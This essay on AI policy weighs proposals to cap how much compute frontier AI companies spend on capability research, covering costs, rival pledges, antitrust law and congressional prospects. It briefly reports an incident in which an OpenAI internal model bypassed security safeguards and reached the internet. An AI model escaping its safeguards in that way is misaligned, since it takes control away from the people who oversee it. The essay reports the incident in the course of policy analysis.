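| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts to train or internally use a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
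| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access close to an employee's |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security |

Lifland supports the first three measures outright, but none of the five limits research compute. A company that passed its tests and observed the waiting period could still use two thirds of its chips for capability research.

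Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He also thinks a company that complies with the law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

These principles go further than a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have required no licence for evaluators and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic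 said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for licensed testers, an administrative process for blocking models, and more freedom for the states. The new position is stronger on all three points, though a list of principles commits a company to less than the text of a bill does.

A test that requires imminent catastrophe would be nearly useless for pacing AI research, because the danger a cap addresses builds up over months and no single step has to look catastrophic. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence held mostly by the company.

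Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company will also wait 14 days before it uses any model that "advances the frontier" in research on future models. The AI Futures Project measures the delay from the postponed pretraining in days and the delay from the 14-day wait in weeks.

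Lotz reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Such limits could be stricter than any cap on compute, but OpenAI has not specified a number for them.

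The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes 23 preparatory measures, none of which would slow research now. Six concern verification technology, which a later cap would also need, and include prize competitions and a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. Seven would protect or extend the American lead over China. Another would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, at least $84 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, which makes them easy to support.

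ptd's safety share would bind companies more directly. They would commit to spending 25% of their compute on safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The percentage comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often takes 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd reads the AI Futures Model as placing Top-Expert-Dominating AI at about 210. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of the length of task AI can complete. If doublings took four months, the commitment would come due about four months before AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

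The safety share would also leave much capability research in place. Larsen and Dean's example company already uses 4% of its compute for other research. If it took the other 21 percentage points it needs from capability research alone, that research would fall from 66% to 45% of its compute, three times what a 15% cap allows. The best argument for a safety share is that, in Gan's model, extra safety compute reduces risk nearly as much when it comes from customer use as when it comes from capability research.

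### OpenAI's 20% promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024, both leaders of the Superalignment team left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune then reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team had never received anything close to that share. Fortune's unnamed sources said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

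OpenAI's promise was hard to check because the company did not publish a total for the compute it had secured or a schedule for handing over the 20%, and no auditor could see its records. Outsiders learned of the shortfall from people who knew the company, nearly a year after the announcement.

OpenAI's pledge also covered a share of a fixed stock of compute, in an industry where chip fleets grow several-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. If "secured" meant roughly the chips it had in 2023, fulfilling the pledge would have taken 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the company's compute at the end of 2025.

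Audited reports of the kind Lifland proposes could have revealed the shortfall within weeks, but they would not have made OpenAI keep its promise, since nobody had the power to penalise the company.

### What a cap would cost a company

Larsen and Dean's example company keeps the chips it moves out of capability research and uses most of them to serve customers. This raises the share of its compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so it can handle 2.7 times as much traffic, but it may have to cut its prices to attract that much.

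Suppose the company earns $10 billion a quarter and already sells all the service it can provide. If every 1% cut in price raises use by *e*%, its revenue after the move is

$10 billion × (51/19)^(1 − 1/*e*).

The company's models would improve more slowly, so it might lose customers to a rival. The last column shows how much of the new revenue it could lose and still earn as much as before.

| Extra use from a 1% price cut | Quarterly revenue after the move | Share it could lose and still break even |
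|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | None |
| 1.5% | $13.9 billion | 28% |
| 2% | $16.4 billion | 39% |
| No price cut needed | $26.8 billion | 63% |

On these figures, the move could pay for itself quite easily. Companies have not already made it, presumably because they think research is worth more to them than the extra sales. Today's research produces the models they will sell next year, and the table leaves that out.

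AI companies value research partly because it keeps them ahead of rivals. A law that slowed every company equally would reduce that part of its value, since no company would fall behind by obeying. The companies might even earn more as a group while all doing less research. A company that slowed down alone could fall behind, so executives can sincerely favour a binding rule and still refuse to slow down first.

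Investors also have reasons to resist binding caps. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, the largest on record. Before the sale, Karpf noted that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and concluded that Amodei's concern about safety was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell after the midterm elections on fears that Democrats would slow data centre construction. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

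### Why rivals may not follow

Amodei thinks good practices can spread without a law, through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

Recent events fit this account, since OpenAI announced its embedded assessors a month after Anthropic let METR in. The White House has also advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Mowshowitz agrees that recruits can have this effect but objects to the wider strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise others' standards, and this speeds up the race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

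The strategy also seems to work best for practices that place little burden on a company. Hosting a team of evaluators takes some desks and staff time, whereas a company that gave up most of its research compute would risk losing its place in the market to a rival.

The companies could try to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. In a September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

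Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit may well fail, since executives can publicly praise the same idea without agreeing to anything. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer steps a company takes alone, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A statutory cap would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its competitors.

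### Opposition in Washington

President Trump has left room for mild AI rules but opposes strict ones. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", but allowed that the government could add guardrails (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). If he vetoed a cap, Congress would need two thirds of the votes in each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

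David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Karpf makes a similar complaint, though he wants tougher enforcement. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require.

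This objection has some force against compulsory tests, which burden small developers more than large ones. It is weaker against a research compute cap with a high threshold, which would exempt startups and restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI. A percentage cap would still favour whichever company owned the most chips.

Other opponents doubt that the speed of research matters as much as advocates think. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, delaying capabilities by a year would give society much less than an extra year to prepare,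 and the effort needed to pass a cap might do more good elsewhere.

Their argument is strongest for effects such as unemployment, which depend on how quickly ordinary employers adopt AI. It is weaker for recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. They take that prospect seriously but do not assume it ends in superintelligence. The case for a cap depends heavily on how likely one thinks that outcome is.

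Officials who disagree about the danger can agree on a mild rule. Suppose one official puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%. A cap would cost the economy $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. That reduction is worth $200 billion to the first official but only $10 billion to the second, so only the first would vote for the cap. A disclosure rule would cost $100 million and remove a hundredth of the risk. That is worth $20 billion to the first official and $1 billion to the second, so both would vote for it.

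### How a binding limit could still come

Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In one of them, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% called development too fast and only 8% too slow. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, adds that a majority of every party, age group and gender held this view.

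These polls asked about the speed of AI, and people want it slower for reasons that include electricity use, job losses and inequality. A cap that moved chips from research to serving customers would do little for someone who objects to data centres, and might worry someone who fears for their job. Such voters might prefer a ban on new data centres.

Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass one but that the White House might not welcome it. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over AI because its winning candidates varied widely and agreed on little. They also think voters in 2028 will judge politicians on whether they did anything about AI, which gives Democrats a reason to pass something. A bill on transparency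 and testing would let them claim a success without settling how much research to allow.

AI company employees could make a cap more credible, because companies compete hard for their skills and the July letter makes it harder to dismiss pacing as an outsider's idea. But the letter does not show that its signatories would accept a 15% limit on their own research.

A serious incident could change the politics quickly. The government has shown it can act fast. Its June export controls kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. IFP fears that politicians under pressure to respond would adopt a crude measure, such as a broad ban on data centres. If advocates had drafted and tested a cap by then, they could at least offer an alternative.

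Voluntary disclosure could also become law, though it may take too long. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory from January 2026, about 28 months later. If a company began publishing audited compute figures in January 2027 and lawmakers moved at the same speed, publication would become mandatory around May 2029. A cap on compute would presumably come later still. Amodei also describes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

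A cap by January 2029 therefore looks unlikely. A 25% chance of passing both houses, followed by a 30% chance of Trump signing it or Congress overriding his veto, would give a total of 7 or 8%. Both inputs are guesses, and a bad enough incident could raise them together. If each doubled, the total would be 30%. The first signs that this forecast was too low would probably appear well before a vote. A senior member of Congress might introduce a bill with a numerical cap, or a frontier company might publish an audited compute allocation and ask the government to hold its rivals to the same share.
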